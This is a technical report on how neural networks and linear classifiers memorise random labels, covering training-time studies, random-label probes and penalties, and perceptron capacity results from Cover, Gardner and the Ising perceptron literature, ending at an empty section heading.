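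When Gu and Tresp trained networks on random labels, they saw something like a start-up delay. Accuracy barely moved during what they called a hunting stage, then rose quickly. They suggested that similar-looking images with different labels pull the weights in opposite directions, so the gradients partly cancel until the network has learned to tell the images apart. This can't fully explain b, because b is as large for true labels as for random ones, and their networks had no hunting stage on true labels.

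Two other studies side with Arpit and colleagues on the direction of the effect. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers (the architecture behind language models) on short token sequences with random labels. They expressed the amount of data as a fraction f of what the model could store at most, which they estimated at 0.785 bits per parameter. The number of epochs needed for 99% training accuracy was approximately

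T ≈ 12.07 × exp(11.1 f)

for f between 0.018 and 0.51. At f = 0.1 this gives 37 epochs, and doubling the data triples it to 111. At f = 0.02 it gives 15 epochs, and doubling the data adds only 4. Changalidis and Härmä (2025), in *Capacity Matters*, had small transformers memorise facts from a medical knowledge base. With 100,000 facts, accuracy hardly improved in the first 15 epochs, while with smaller sets it rose quickly in the first 5 or 6. Medical facts have some structure, so this is weaker evidence about pure memorisation.

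| Study | Network | What the network had to fit | Stopping point | Epochs needed as the training set grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arpit and colleagues | MLP | Digits, some replaced by noise images | 100% training accuracy | More |
| Attri and Guth | Convolutional | Photographs with random labels, or random pixels | 95% (for the formula) | Fewer |
| Song and Ye | Small transformer | Token sequences with random labels | 99% | More |
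| Changalidis and Härmä | Small transformer | Medical facts | Fixed number of epochs | More |

Song and Ye's formula suggests a way to reconcile their result with Attri and Guth's. Storing 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits. Attri and Guth's network had at least 3.5 million weights, so at 0.785 bits per weight the labels would fill at most 6% of its capacity. The 0.785 figure comes from a different architecture, so it is only a rough guide, but this far below capacity the formula rises slowly, and a falling start-up term could outweigh that rise. The same argument does not resolve the discrepancy with Arpit and colleagues. Their MLP had about 20 million weights, so the labels would have filled about 1% of its capacity, yet the number of epochs went up.

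The stopping rule could also matter. Training to 100% accuracy continues until the slowest example is learned, and a larger training set is likely to have a slower one. But Attri and Guth say that the number of presentations needed for *complete* memorisation fell as well. Other possible explanations are that they used momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, and convolutional networks instead of MLPs. They had one run per setting, call their formula descriptive, and do not discuss the earlier result. Finding out which of these differences is responsible would require running both designs on the same network, with the same stopping rule and several random seeds.

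### What networks learn from random labels

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, found that a network's layers can still represent differences between the true classes after training on random labels. They trained networks on entirely random labels, then used the true labels of the training images to find the directions each class mainly occupied in a layer's outputs. They assigned each new image to the class whose directions were closest in angle to the layer's output for that image. This gave 95% accuracy on MNIST and 69% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, although the networks' own predictions were at chance. On CIFAR-100 it gave only 4%, where chance is 1%.

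The classifier had the true labels, and digits are easy to tell apart even from raw pixels, so these results show that the information survived training, but not that training created it. A harder test used networks trained with 80% of the labels redrawn at random, and gave the classifier only the same corrupted labels. When applied to the later layers, the classifier still got over 80% of new MNIST digits right, while the network itself got 34%.

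Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, proved that the first layer picks up something definite about the inputs. Suppose that the inputs form a Gaussian cloud centred on zero with covariance Σₓ. The cloud has principal axes (the eigenvectors of Σₓ), and its variance along each axis is the corresponding eigenvalue. Suppose also that the starting weights of the first layer favour no direction and that the labels are independent of the inputs. Then, after any number of training steps, the first-layer weights have mean zero and their covariance Σ_w is aligned with Σₓ. If the cloud has a different variance along every axis, this means that Σ_w has the same axes. The proof is an argument from symmetry:

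1. Take any rotation or reflection G that leaves the cloud unchanged. For a flat cloud that is wider than it is tall, G could flip the picture top to bottom.
2. Apply G to all the inputs and all the starting weights of the first layer, and leave the labels alone. The new starting point is exactly as likely as the old one, because the labels never depended on the inputs.
3. The first layer uses the inputs only through the sums w·x, and (Gw)·(Gx) = w·x. Every later layer therefore computes what it did before, and each training step for the first layer is the old step with G applied to it.
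4. After training, the weights w and Gw are therefore equally likely.

In the flat cloud, (w₁, w₂) and (w₁, −w₂) are equally likely, so the average of the product w₁w₂ equals its own negative and is therefore zero. The two coordinates of the weights are uncorrelated, so the axes of Σ_w are horizontal and vertical, like those of the cloud. Flipping both coordinates shows in the same way that the mean is zero. Step 2 does not hold in general for true labels, because flipping a coordinate of a cat image may produce an image that doesn't look like a cat.

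The proposition covers any architecture above the first layer and most training methods, but it is weaker than it seems. Before training, the weights are spread evenly in all directions, which already counts as being aligned with any cloud of inputs. Training changes how much the weights vary along each axis. Maennel and colleagues write f(σ) for the standard deviation of the weights along an axis on which the inputs have standard deviation σ. In their experiments f typically rose and then fell, though either the rise or the fall could be missing. They suggest, without proof, that weights grow faster along axes where the inputs vary more, until one axis would dominate all the others and training compensates.

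The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs and applies to averages over many training runs or to infinitely wide layers. With 3 × 3 patches of CIFAR-10 images, the alignment was approximate but far closer than with randomly chosen axes. The alignment also appeared with true labels, probably because such a small patch is almost independent of what the whole picture shows. Input covariance matters in simpler models too, since in the Gaussian theory it alone determines how well a linear model can fit random labels.

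Maennel and colleagues tested whether training on random labels helps later learning. They trained networks on random labels, replaced the output layer, and then trained them on different images. The first round of training could help simply because it usually makes the weights larger, which changes the effective size of later steps. They therefore scaled each layer's weights back to their original size before the second round, except in ResNet18, where they saw no obvious way to do it. The pre-trained networks still often learned faster than new ones, both on true labels and on fresh random labels.

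In a small convolutional network, the covariance of the first-layer filters accounted for almost all of the gain. Drawing entirely new filters at random from a Gaussian with the same covariance worked just as well as keeping the trained ones. Maennel and colleagues could even skip the random labels. They took the 16 directions in which image patches vary most, used them as filters, passed the images through, and repeated the procedure for the next layer. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 images with true labels when all three convolutional layers started in a given way:

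| Starting filters | Training, 100 steps | Test, 100 steps | Training, 1,000 steps | Test, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random start | 31% | 31% | 58% | 53% |
| Pre-trained on random labels | 41% | 39% | 78% | 57% |
| 16 directions of greatest variance | 44% | 43% | 68% | 59% |
| 16 directions of least variance | 15% | 15% | 47% | 44% |

The filters computed from the data do as well as the pre-trained ones on the test images. But after 1,000 steps, the pre-trained network is ten points ahead on the training images, so the covariance doesn't explain everything the network gained from pre-training.

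Pre-training on random labels can also do harm. In one experiment with VGG16, a deeper convolutional network, it sped up later training when there were 5 random classes but slowed it down when there were 50 and the starting weights were slightly larger. Training slowed because many units in the later layers began to output zero for every image as soon as the new task started, and stayed that way, which left the network with less capacity. A unit outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative, and if it does so for every image, it receives no gradient and cannot recover. Making the layers wider reduced the problem.

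Maennel and colleagues trained more than 3,000 networks with randomly chosen settings and report that pre-training very often helps and rarely hurts. Their evidence is somewhat weaker than that claim. ResNet18 trained faster after pre-training in every ImageNet run, but ResNet18 was the architecture without rescaling, and in one of the two ImageNet series no other architecture benefited. Pre-training also mainly improves speed. In the VGG16 experiment, final test accuracy on true labels was lower after pre-training, even in the case where the network learned faster.

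### Random-label heads on ordinary networks

In the experiments so far, networks could fit the labels only by memorising them. Becker and colleagues wanted to measure memorisation while a network learns its normal task, so they used the extra output layer, or head, described earlier. Their main example is a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. This type of network cuts an image into patches and processes them together. They also gave each image one of 100,000 random labels. Only the head learned from these labels, so they did not affect the rest of the network.

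By the end of training, the head predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. When Becker and colleagues froze an untrained network and trained only the head, the head failed. It also failed when they attached it after the first of the network's 12 layers, and it did better the deeper they placed it. The ability to fit random labels therefore came from training on true labels. It is less clear whether this is memorisation. The score measures how easily a linear layer can tell individual images apart, and a network that separates its training images finely might do so for new images too.

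The head can also serve as a brake. If q is the probability that the head gives to the correct random label, the penalty is

−λ log(1 − q)

which grows without limit as q approaches 1. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, and without it the term would reward memorisation.) The penalty acts only on the main network, which learns to produce features that the head cannot use, while the head keeps trying to predict the labels.

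On ImageNet, the best setting of λ raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, and lowered training accuracy. When Becker and colleagues redrew the random labels in every epoch, so that there was nothing to memorise, the gain disappeared. On CIFAR-100, the penalty reduced the head's accuracy to chance and left training accuracy unchanged, but test accuracy fell. The same happened with a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, so the dataset seems to matter more than the architecture.

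Becker and colleagues think the reason is the number of examples per class. If a class has only a few, the features they share may be accidental, and a network does better to memorise the individual images. Several of their results support this. The penalty stopped helping when they used small fractions of ImageNet. In a version of ImageNet with very uneven classes, the penalised network failed to learn classes with fewer than about 80 training images. When they added wrong labels, which can only mislead, the penalty helped a lot. Part of the damage on CIFAR-100 occurs because some of its test images are near-copies of training images, so memorising those training images directly improves test accuracy.

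The penalty also tends to shift memorisation to other layers. When it was applied to the last layer of the vision transformer, the random labels became harder to predict from that layer but easier to predict from layers 2 to 6. Applying it to all 12 layers suppressed the score in every layer, but test accuracy no longer improved.

Becker and colleagues also compared their measure with an older one from Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang, who call an example memorised if a network tends to classify it correctly only when it was in the training set. Across the training images of CIFAR-100, the two measures had a correlation of 0.08. Noise in the new measure doesn't explain this low figure, since repeated estimates of it correlated at about 0.9. The two measures capture different properties of an image. An ordinary photograph of a cat scores low on the older measure because a network can classify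 it from other cats, but its random label may still be easy to predict if the network keeps it distinct from those cats. An odd-looking truck can score high on the older measure whether or not a linear layer can recover its random label.

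## How many random labels a linear classifier can fit

A perceptron can fit two random labels per weight, and this number depends on few properties of the inputs. We can derive it with a counting argument, whereas we usually have to train a deep network to find out how many random labels it can fit.

Suppose each of n = αp inputs is labelled by a fair coin toss. The capacity of a class of classifiers is the value α_c such that, as p grows, the probability that some classifier in the class fits every label tends to 1 if α < α_c and to 0 if α > α_c. This definition requires only that suitable weights exist, even if no training algorithm would find them. For a perceptron with unrestricted weights, this distinction hardly matters, because the perceptron training rule finds a separating hyperplane in a finite number of steps whenever one exists.

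### Counting the labelings

Inputs are in general position if every set of p of them is linearly independent. In the plane, this means that no two points lie on the same line through the origin. Let L(n, p) be the number of labelings of n such points that a hyperplane through the origin can produce. The formula for it usually goes by the name of Cover's 1965 counting theorem, but Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, had already proved it:

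L(n, p) = 2 Σ C(n−1, k), summed over k = 0, 1, …, p−1

Here C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n−1. Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, trace the geometry to Jakob Steiner, who proved the two- and three-dimensional cases in 1826, and to Ludwig Schläfli, who extended them to any dimension.

The proof adds one point at a time:

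1. Take a labelling of the first n points that some hyperplane produces, and add a new point x.
2. If one of the hyperplanes that produce this labelling passes through x, we can tilt it slightly either way and give x either label without disturbing the others. The old labelling then leads to two new ones. Otherwise the label of x is forced, and the old labelling leads to one.
3. So L(n+1, p) equals L(n, p) plus the number of labelings of the first n points that a hyperplane through x can produce.
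4. A hyperplane through x has weights at right angles to x. That leaves p−1 free directions, and only the parts of the other points in those directions affect their scores. The number in step 3 is therefore L(n, p−1).

This gives L(n+1, p) = L(n, p) + L(n, p−1). A single point can have either label, so L(1, p) = 2. With one coordinate, the only choice is the sign of the weight, so L(n, 1) = 2. For p = 2, the counts for n = 1 to 4 are therefore 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the last is the eight out of sixteen from the four-point example. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, iterates the recursion for general p, which produces binomial coefficients as in Pascal's triangle.

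### The jump at two examples per coordinate

Dividing L(n, p) by 2ⁿ gives the probability that a perceptron can fit coin-toss labels. It equals the probability of getting at most p−1 heads in n−1 tosses of a fair coin. With p = 100:

- For n = 150, we need at most 99 heads in 149 tosses. This fails only about twice in 100,000 tries.
- For n = 200, we need at most 99 heads in 199 tosses. Either the heads or the tails must number 99 or fewer, and never both, so the probability is exactly 1/2.
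- For n = 250, we need at most 99 heads in 249 tosses, which has a probability of about 0.0007.

Cover also imagined the examples arriving one by one until the perceptron first fails. The number it can fit has the same distribution as the number of tosses it takes to get p heads. Its mean is 2p, as James Koford had conjectured, and its standard deviation is √(2p). For p = 100 that is 200 examples, give or take 14. For p = 10,000 it is 20,000, give or take 141, which is less than 1%. The uncertainty grows in absolute terms but shrinks relative to 2p, so the probability falls more and more steeply as a function of α:

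| Coordinates p | Probability of a fit, α = 1.8 | α = 2 | α = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.999999 | 0.5 | 0.00001 |

Many linear classifiers also have an offset, so the hyperplane need not pass through the origin. The offset acts as an extra coordinate equal to 1 for every input, which moves the halfway point from 2p to 2(p+1) examples. *Fundamental limits of distributed multiclass classification from simple binary decisions* (Papageorgiou, Nomula and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with an offset, the probability of a fit is at most exp(−ε²(n−1)/4) if p is at most (1−ε)(n−1)/2. With 1,000 coordinates and 2,501 examples, ε is 0.2 and the probability is below 2 in 100 billion.

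A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a perceptron trained on the raw pixels of all 50,000 training images has α = 50,000/3,072 ≈ 16. If the images are in general position, it could fit random binary labels for about 6,100 of them. To fit random labels for all 50,000, as Zhang and colleagues' networks did, a linear classifier would need inputs with many more coordinates.

Even when a perceptron fits every training label, those labels may not determine its answer on a new point. Cover called a new point ambiguous if hyperplanes that fit the training labels can put it on either side. By step 2 of the proof, the new point is ambiguous for L(n, p−1) of the L(n, p) labelings that can be fitted. For p = 100 and n = 200 that is about 89% of them. In the proportional limit the share is 1 up to α = 2 and 1/(α−1) beyond it, which is still a third at α = 4. Linear classifiers that have memorised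 the same labels can therefore easily classify new inputs differently, as Attri and Guth's networks did.

### What the count requires of the inputs

The proof assumes no distribution for the points. The count is the same for any fixed set of points in general position, and only the labels are random. Cover called the problem "combinatorial rather than probabilistic". The points can come from a Gaussian cloud, several clouds, or a cloud stretched a thousandfold in one direction. If they are drawn independently from one distribution, they are in general position with probability one as long as every hyperplane through the origin has probability zero, which is true of any distribution with a density.

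Duplicate points break the condition. If B in the four-point example is a second copy of A, no hyperplane can give the two copies different labels, so only the labelings of three distinct points remain and the count drops from eight to six. The same happens if B is the exact opposite of A, because the two must have different labels. Pixel values are whole numbers, so such coincidences can occur in photographs, though a few among thousands of images barely change the total.

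Low-rank inputs reduce capacity more. If all the inputs lie in an r-dimensional subspace, the perceptron has only r useful coordinates, even if each input has more. With p = 100 and r = 50, the halfway point is at 100 examples instead of 200. This holds only if the inputs lie exactly in the subspace. If they deviate from it by even a millionth of their length and are in general position, the halfway point returns to 2p. The weights that fit the labels may then have to be very large, which matters if there is a ridge penalty.

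J. G. Wendel published a closely related theorem in 1962, which gives the probability that n random points all lie in one half-space. The two results are connected by reflecting every input labelled −1 through the origin. A perceptron fits the labels if and only if all the resulting points lie on the positive side of its hyperplane, so Wendel's probability is also L(n, p)/2ⁿ. For example, four random points on an ordinary sphere share a hemisphere with probability 14/16, or 7/8. Wendel had no random labels, so he had to assume that reflecting any of the points leaves their joint distribution unchanged. In a random-label task, the random labels provide this symmetry, so the inputs don't need it.

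Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, apply Wendel's theorem to a problem where every point has the same label. They train a linear classifier with an offset on n points from a Gaussian cloud. The classifier generalises perfectly only if its boundary moves infinitely far away. When n < 2p, a hyperplane through the origin can have all the points on one side, and training ends in an imperfect classifier. When n > 2p, the classifier eventually generalises perfectly, but this can take arbitrarily long if n is only just above 2p and the cloud is wide.

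The theorem also covers curved boundaries when the boundary's formula is linear in its weights. Ellipses, parabolas and hyperbolas in the plane all have equations in the six terms 1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². A classifier that uses a weighted sum of these terms has p = 6, and it can fit half of all labelings of 12 points if no six of them lie on one such curve. Cover therefore described the capacity as two patterns per adjustable weight.

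### Gardner's volume of solutions

Counting shows whether any weights fit the labels, but not how many do. In 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner studied what fraction of the possible weights fit. Only the direction of the weights affects the sign of the score, so this fraction, V, is the share of all directions that fit every training label. Each example excludes the half of the directions that give it the wrong sign. V therefore shrinks as examples accumulate, and the capacity is the point where it typically reaches zero.

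The average of V over labellings cannot be used to find that point. Apart from borderline cases, each direction fits exactly one of the 2ⁿ labellings, so the average is 2⁻ⁿ at every α, with no transition at α = 2. Beyond α = 2, almost all labellings have V = 0, and the small fraction that can be fitted accounts for the whole average. To describe a typical labelling, Gardner needed the average of log V, which is much harder to compute.

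Physicists handle such averages with the replica method, which starts from an identity:

E[log V] = lim (E[Vʳ] − 1)/r as r → 0

For a whole number r, Vʳ is the probability that r independently drawn weight vectors, the replicas, all fit the same labels. Averaging over Gaussian inputs and random labels gives an expression that depends only on the overlaps, the cosines of the angles between replicas. The simplest version of the method assumes that every pair has the same overlap q. One then treats r as a continuous number and lets it go to zero, which is not rigorous.

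With few examples, two typical solutions are almost at right angles and q is near 0. As α rises, the solutions occupy a smaller region and q increases, reaching 1 at α = 2, in agreement with Cover.

The method is worth the trouble because it also answers questions that counting can't, including how many errors the best perceptron makes above capacity. Gardner used it to find the capacity when every example must clear a margin κ. With weights of length 1, the requirement is yᵢ(θ·xᵢ) ≥ κ for all i. If the inputs form a Gaussian cloud with variance 1 in every direction, then

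α_c(κ) = 1 / E[max(0, κ + g)²]

where g is a standard Gaussian variable. At κ = 0 the expectation is half the variance of g, or 1/2, so the capacity is 2. A margin of 0.5 lowers it to about 0.96, and a margin of 1 to about 0.52. Asking for every point to be one standard deviation away from the boundary therefore costs nearly three quarters of the capacity. Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*, credit Mariya Shcherbina and Brunello Tirozzi with a rigorous proof of Gardner's prediction for all κ ≥ 0.

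When a positive margin is required, general position no longer determines how many labelings a linear classifier can fit. Stretching the cloud of points changes distances, and so changes which labelings can be separated with that margin. The count therefore depends on the Gaussian assumption or a substitute for it.

Physicists later applied the method to two-layer networks. Capacity also extends to structured data. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which all the inputs in a related group share one random label.

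### Weights restricted to ±1

When each weight can only be +1 or −1, physicists call the classifier the Ising perceptron, after a model of magnets. There are 2ᵖ possible weight vectors, and each fits n random labels with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the expected number that fit is 2^(p−n). Above α = 1, this number goes to zero as p grows. The capacity is therefore at most 1, half the capacity with unrestricted weights.

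Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard used the replica method in 1989 to predict that the capacity for binary weights is about 0.833. They looked for the point beyond which a typical draw has no solutions. The criterion used for unrestricted weights, q reaching 1, would give 4/π ≈ 1.27, which the simple count rules out. The average number of solutions is also misleading. At α = 0.9 it is 2^(0.1p), which grows without limit, yet for large p there is almost always no solution, because a few exceptional draws have so many solutions that they dominate the average.

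In the late 1990s, Jeong Han Kim and James Roche, and independently Michel Talagrand, showed that the capacity is below 0.996. Altschuler and Tikhomirov (2024), in *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron*, lowered this bound to 0.847 by refining the expected-number argument. For the lower bound, Ding and Sun showed that solutions exist at every α below the predicted value with a probability that does not vanish as p grows. Sharp-threshold theorems imply that this probability tends to 1. Xu (2019), in *Sharp threshold for the Ising perceptron model*, proved one for inputs with ±1 coordinates, and Shuta Nakajima and Nike Sun later proved one for a wider family that includes Gaussian inputs. Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, then proved the matching upper bound.

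Both matching bounds were conditional. Ding and Sun assumed that a certain function of one variable is negative everywhere except at two points, and Huang assumed that a function of two variables is never positive on the plane. Numerical calculations supported both assumptions but, because of rounding errors, did not prove them. Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, proved both with interval arithmetic, in which the computer tracks a guaranteed error range for every number. For Huang's condition, he first changed coordinates to turn the infinite plane into a bounded region. Some constants in the preprint of Ding and Sun's paper failed this stricter check, so he corrected that part of the argument.

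His calculation puts the capacity between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600. His theorem covers Gaussian inputs and many others, including those with ±1 coordinates, but only without a margin.

### Capacity and VC dimension

The VC dimension is a stricter standard than capacity in one respect, because it requires a class to realise *every* labelling of some set of inputs. For a perceptron without an offset, it is p. The formula gives L(n, p) = 2ⁿ for n ≤ p, but L(p+1, p) = 2^(p+1) − 2, so the perceptron cannot fit exactly two labellings of p+1 points, one the reverse of the other. For p = 100, it fails on two of the 2¹⁰¹ labellings of 101 points, which is enough to limit its VC dimension to 100. A random labelling will practically never be one of those two, and the perceptron can still fit typical labellings until n is close to 200.

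Abbara and colleagues give a general upper bound of 2v/p on the capacity, where v is the VC dimension and p is the number of coordinates. The bound follows from Sauer's lemma, by which a class of VC dimension v can realise at most C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, v) labelings of n points. Once n exceeds 2v by any fixed percentage, this sum is a vanishing share of the 2ⁿ possible labelings as v grows. The ordinary perceptron attains the bound, since its capacity is 2 and its VC dimension is p. For ±1 weights, the bound implies a VC dimension of at least about 0.42p.

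No similar inequality holds in the other direction, because a single favourable set of inputs can give a class a large VC dimension, while its capacity depends on typical inputs.

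## The error curve once there are too many examples to fit

The capacity is the point where perfect memorisation ends, but it doesn't determine how many labels a perceptron gets wrong beyond that point. With ten random labels per weight, a trained perceptron can't fit them all, but it still gets well over half right. For inputs from a single Gaussian distribution, the average loss and the fraction of wrong labels are known functions of α = n/p, and for least squares we can derive them by hand.

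### Least squares as a projection

Least squares means minimising the average square loss with no penalty. Write the n labels as a single vector y. Its entries are all ±1, so its squared length is n. Any choice of weights also produces n scores, which form another vector of the same kind. As the weights vary, the score vectors fill a flat subspace through the origin. If n is at least p and the inputs have full rank (no coordinate is a combination of the others), this subspace has p dimensions. Least squares picks the point in it that is closest to y, which is the projection of y onto the subspace. The average loss follows in four steps:

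1. The part of y that the scores miss lies in the n − p directions at right angles to the subspace.
2. The subspace depends only on the inputs, and the labels are independent of the inputs. We can therefore hold the subspace fixed and average over the coin tosses.
3. Along a direction u of length 1, the component of y is Σ uᵢyᵢ. Its mean square is Σ uᵢ² = 1, because the labels are independent with mean 0 and variance 1.
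4. The missed part therefore has a mean squared length of n − p. Dividing by n and halving gives the average training loss, ½(1 − p/n).

If n ≤ p and the inputs are linearly independent, the subspace is the whole n-dimensional space, so the scores can match the labels exactly and the loss is zero.

| Examples per dimension, α | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average training loss | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.45 |

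As examples are added, the curve approaches 0.5, the loss of a classifier that gives every input a score of zero. On average, each weight accounts for one unit of the labels' squared length, so with ten examples per weight, the weights account for only a tenth of the total.

The four points of the first section have α = 2. Over their sixteen labelings, the least-squares loss takes the values 0.05, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.45, four times each, and the average is exactly 0.25. The formula for the average holds at any size, but with four points the loss for a particular labeling can be far from the average. With 200 points from a Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions, the standard deviation of the loss is about 0.025, and it falls to 0.0025 with 20,000 points in 10,000 dimensions.

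Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, obtained the same curve from gradient descent. They trained a linear network on outputs that combined a linear rule with noise of variance σ², and calculated the error throughout training. After long training, the average squared training error is (1 − 1/α)σ² above α = 1 and zero below it. This error does not depend on the rule, because the network fits the rule perfectly once it has enough examples, and only the noise it cannot fit remains. Random ±1 labels are the case with no rule and σ² = 1. Advani and Saxe define the error without the factor of ½. Simulations with 300 coordinates agreed closely with the calculation at α = ½, 1 and 2.

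The projection argument doesn't use the Gaussian assumption, but it gives only the average square loss, not the number of labels that end up with the wrong sign, and it doesn't work for other losses.

### The equations for a general convex loss

The general theory follows one training example. Suppose we train the classifier on all the other examples and then look at the score ω that it gives to this one. The label y has had no influence on ω, so ω is just the score of a new input. For a Gaussian cloud centred on zero, it is a Gaussian variable with mean zero and some variance q. Now we add the example to the training set. The loss pulls its score towards the label, while the other examples resist. The new score is the z that minimises

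ℓ(z, y) + (z − ω)²/(2V)

Mathematicians call the function that takes ω to this z the proximal operator of the loss, or prox(ω) for short. The number V measures how easily a single example can move its own score. The score stays close to ω when V is near zero, and depends almost entirely on the loss when V is large.

We still need the values of V and q, and these depend on how hard all the examples pull together. Let f(ω) = (prox(ω) − ω)/V be the pull on one example, and define two averages over ω and the labels:

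a = −E[f′(ω)]  and  b = E[f(ω)²]

Here a measures how stiffly a typical example resists having its score changed, and b is the mean squared pull. If s₁, …, s_p are the variances of the cloud along its principal axes, then

V = (1/α) × the average of s/(λ + as) over the axes

q = (b/α) × the average of s²/(λ + as)² over the axes

Since a and b depend on V and q, we need the pair of values that satisfies all the equations at once, called a fixed point. The average training loss, without the penalty term, is then E[ℓ(prox(ω), y)]. Physicists get these equations from the replica method, and for convex losses there is also a rigorous proof.

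This rearranges the equations in Gerace and colleagues. Their general formula lacks the minus sign in a, but their square-loss version is correct. Their λ corresponds to αλ here, because their equations use a loss summed over the examples, whereas this report's λ goes with an average.

### Solving them for the square loss

For the square loss, prox(ω) = (ω + Vy)/(1 + V), a weighted average of the old score and the label. The pull is f = (y − ω)/(1 + V), so a = 1/(1 + V) and b = (1 + q)/(1 + V)². With no penalty, λ = 0 and every s cancels. What is left is

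V = (1 + V)/α  and  q = (1 + q)/α

and therefore V = q = 1/(α − 1) for α > 1. Putting these into the average loss, (1 + q)/(2(1 + V)²), gives ½(1 − 1/α) again.

The variances also cancel for every other convex loss without a penalty. If we stretch the cloud along some axis, we can divide the matching weight by the same factor and keep all the scores the same. Gerace and colleagues use this change of variables to prove that the covariance of a full-rank Gaussian cloud does not affect the unregularised training loss.

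At α = 2, both V and q are 1, so the score after training is (ω + y)/2. Take an example with the label +1. If ω was −0.4, training raises the score to 0.3 and the perceptron gets the label right. If ω was −1.5, the score only reaches −0.25 and the label is still wrong. In general, an example labelled +1 ends up on the wrong side if ω < −V. The share of misclassified training points is therefore Q(V/√q), where Q(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds x. With V = q = 1/(α − 1), this becomes

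share of training labels wrong = Q(1/√(α − 1))

The fraction of labels given the wrong sign is about 16% at α = 2, 28% at α = 4 and 37% at α = 10. Just above the threshold, at α = 1.1, it is below 0.1%, although the average loss is already 0.045, because the scores are still close to their targets of +1 and −1.

When α is large, the perceptron's share of wrong labels is close to ½ − 0.4/√α, so halving its advantage over chance takes four times as many examples. The square loss approaches ½ faster, because the gap is 1/(2α) and halves when α doubles.

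The *number* of labels that the perceptron gets right beyond chance still grows with more examples. With 100 coordinates, it rises from about 68 for 200 examples to about 131 for 1,000. So extra examples don't erase what the perceptron has memorised, but they increasingly outnumber its weights.

All these formulas depend on n and p only through their ratio, so a thousand examples in 500 dimensions give the same curve as a million in 500,000, apart from random fluctuations. At α ≈ 16, the value for the raw pixels of CIFAR-10, least squares would get about 40% of random binary labels wrong if the points came from a Gaussian cloud. Real images don't come from a single Gaussian cloud, and the next section examines how much this matters.

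### Why the hinge loss holds out until α = 2

At α = 2, the loss for least squares is halfway to its limit, whereas the unregularised hinge loss is only about to rise from zero. The square loss is zero only when every score equals its label exactly, which means solving n equations with p unknowns. For random labels on typical inputs, this stops being possible at n = p. The hinge loss is zero when every score is at least 1 on the correct side, and any weights that separate the labels can be scaled up to achieve this. It therefore stays at zero until separation fails, at n = 2p by the counting argument.

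Between α = 1 and α = 2, least squares may get some labels wrong even though other weights would get all of them right. The square loss also penalises scores that are too far on the correct side, so the weights that minimise it can misclassify one example to keep several others from overshooting.

The fixed-point equations give the same threshold. In the limit of a vanishing penalty, Farné and colleagues find that V grows without bound below α = 2, so training can move every score to where the hinge loss wants it. For purely random labels, their equation for q reduces to

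q = α E[max(0, 1 + √q g)²]

where g is a standard Gaussian variable. Dividing by q turns this into Gardner's capacity formula with margin κ = 1/√q. The weights found by the hinge loss are the shortest ones that put every score at 1 or beyond, which is the same as separating the labels with the widest possible margin. For a cloud with variance 1 in every direction, q is the squared length of these weights, which goes to infinity at α = 2 as the margin shrinks to zero.

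Above α = 2 the equations have no simple solution, but we can solve them numerically. With no penalty, the hinge loss leaves about 25% of the training labels wrong at α = 4 and 36% at α = 10, compared with 28% and 37% for least squares. The choice of loss makes very little difference once there are many examples per weight, although it matters a great deal near the threshold. Neither loss directly minimises the number of wrong labels, so other weights may get fewer wrong.

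### What a ridge penalty does to the curve

With a positive λ there is no longer any sharp threshold in the square loss. The penalty keeps the weights shorter than an exact fit would need, so the loss is above zero at every α. These are the solutions for a cloud with variance 1 in every direction:

| α | Square loss, λ → 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | Labels wrong, λ → 0 | λ = 1 | λ → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
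| 0.5 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.104 | 0% | 0.1% | 8% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.078 | 0.224 | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.259 | 0.337 | 16% | 19% | 24% |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.412 | 28% | 29% | 31% |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.451 | 0.463 | 37% | 37% | 38% |

A small penalty mainly smooths the corner in the error curve at α = 1. By α = 10 it makes hardly any difference, because the labels outnumber the weights so heavily that the weight vector is short even without the penalty.

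In the last column, an infinite penalty forces the weights to zero, yet the perceptron still gets most of its training labels right because the sign of a score depends only on the direction of the weights. As the weights shrink, their direction approaches that of Σ yᵢxᵢ, the sum of the inputs with each one multiplied by its label. An example's own term contributes about p to its score on the correct side, and the other n − 1 terms contribute noise with a standard deviation of about √(np). The perceptron therefore gets the label wrong with probability Q(p/√(np)) = Q(1/√α). Farné and colleagues obtain this limit from the fixed-point equations and point out that it is the same for the hinge loss. Near a score of zero, both losses pull every example towards its label with equal strength.

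The penalty also makes the error curve depend on the covariance again, because the variances s no longer cancel. For example, doubling every coordinate of the inputs has the same effect on the loss as dividing λ by four. With λ fixed, inputs that vary a lot along a few axes and little along the rest have a different curve from inputs that vary equally along every axis, because fitting labels along the narrow axes takes large weights, which increase the penalty.

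### The peak in the test loss

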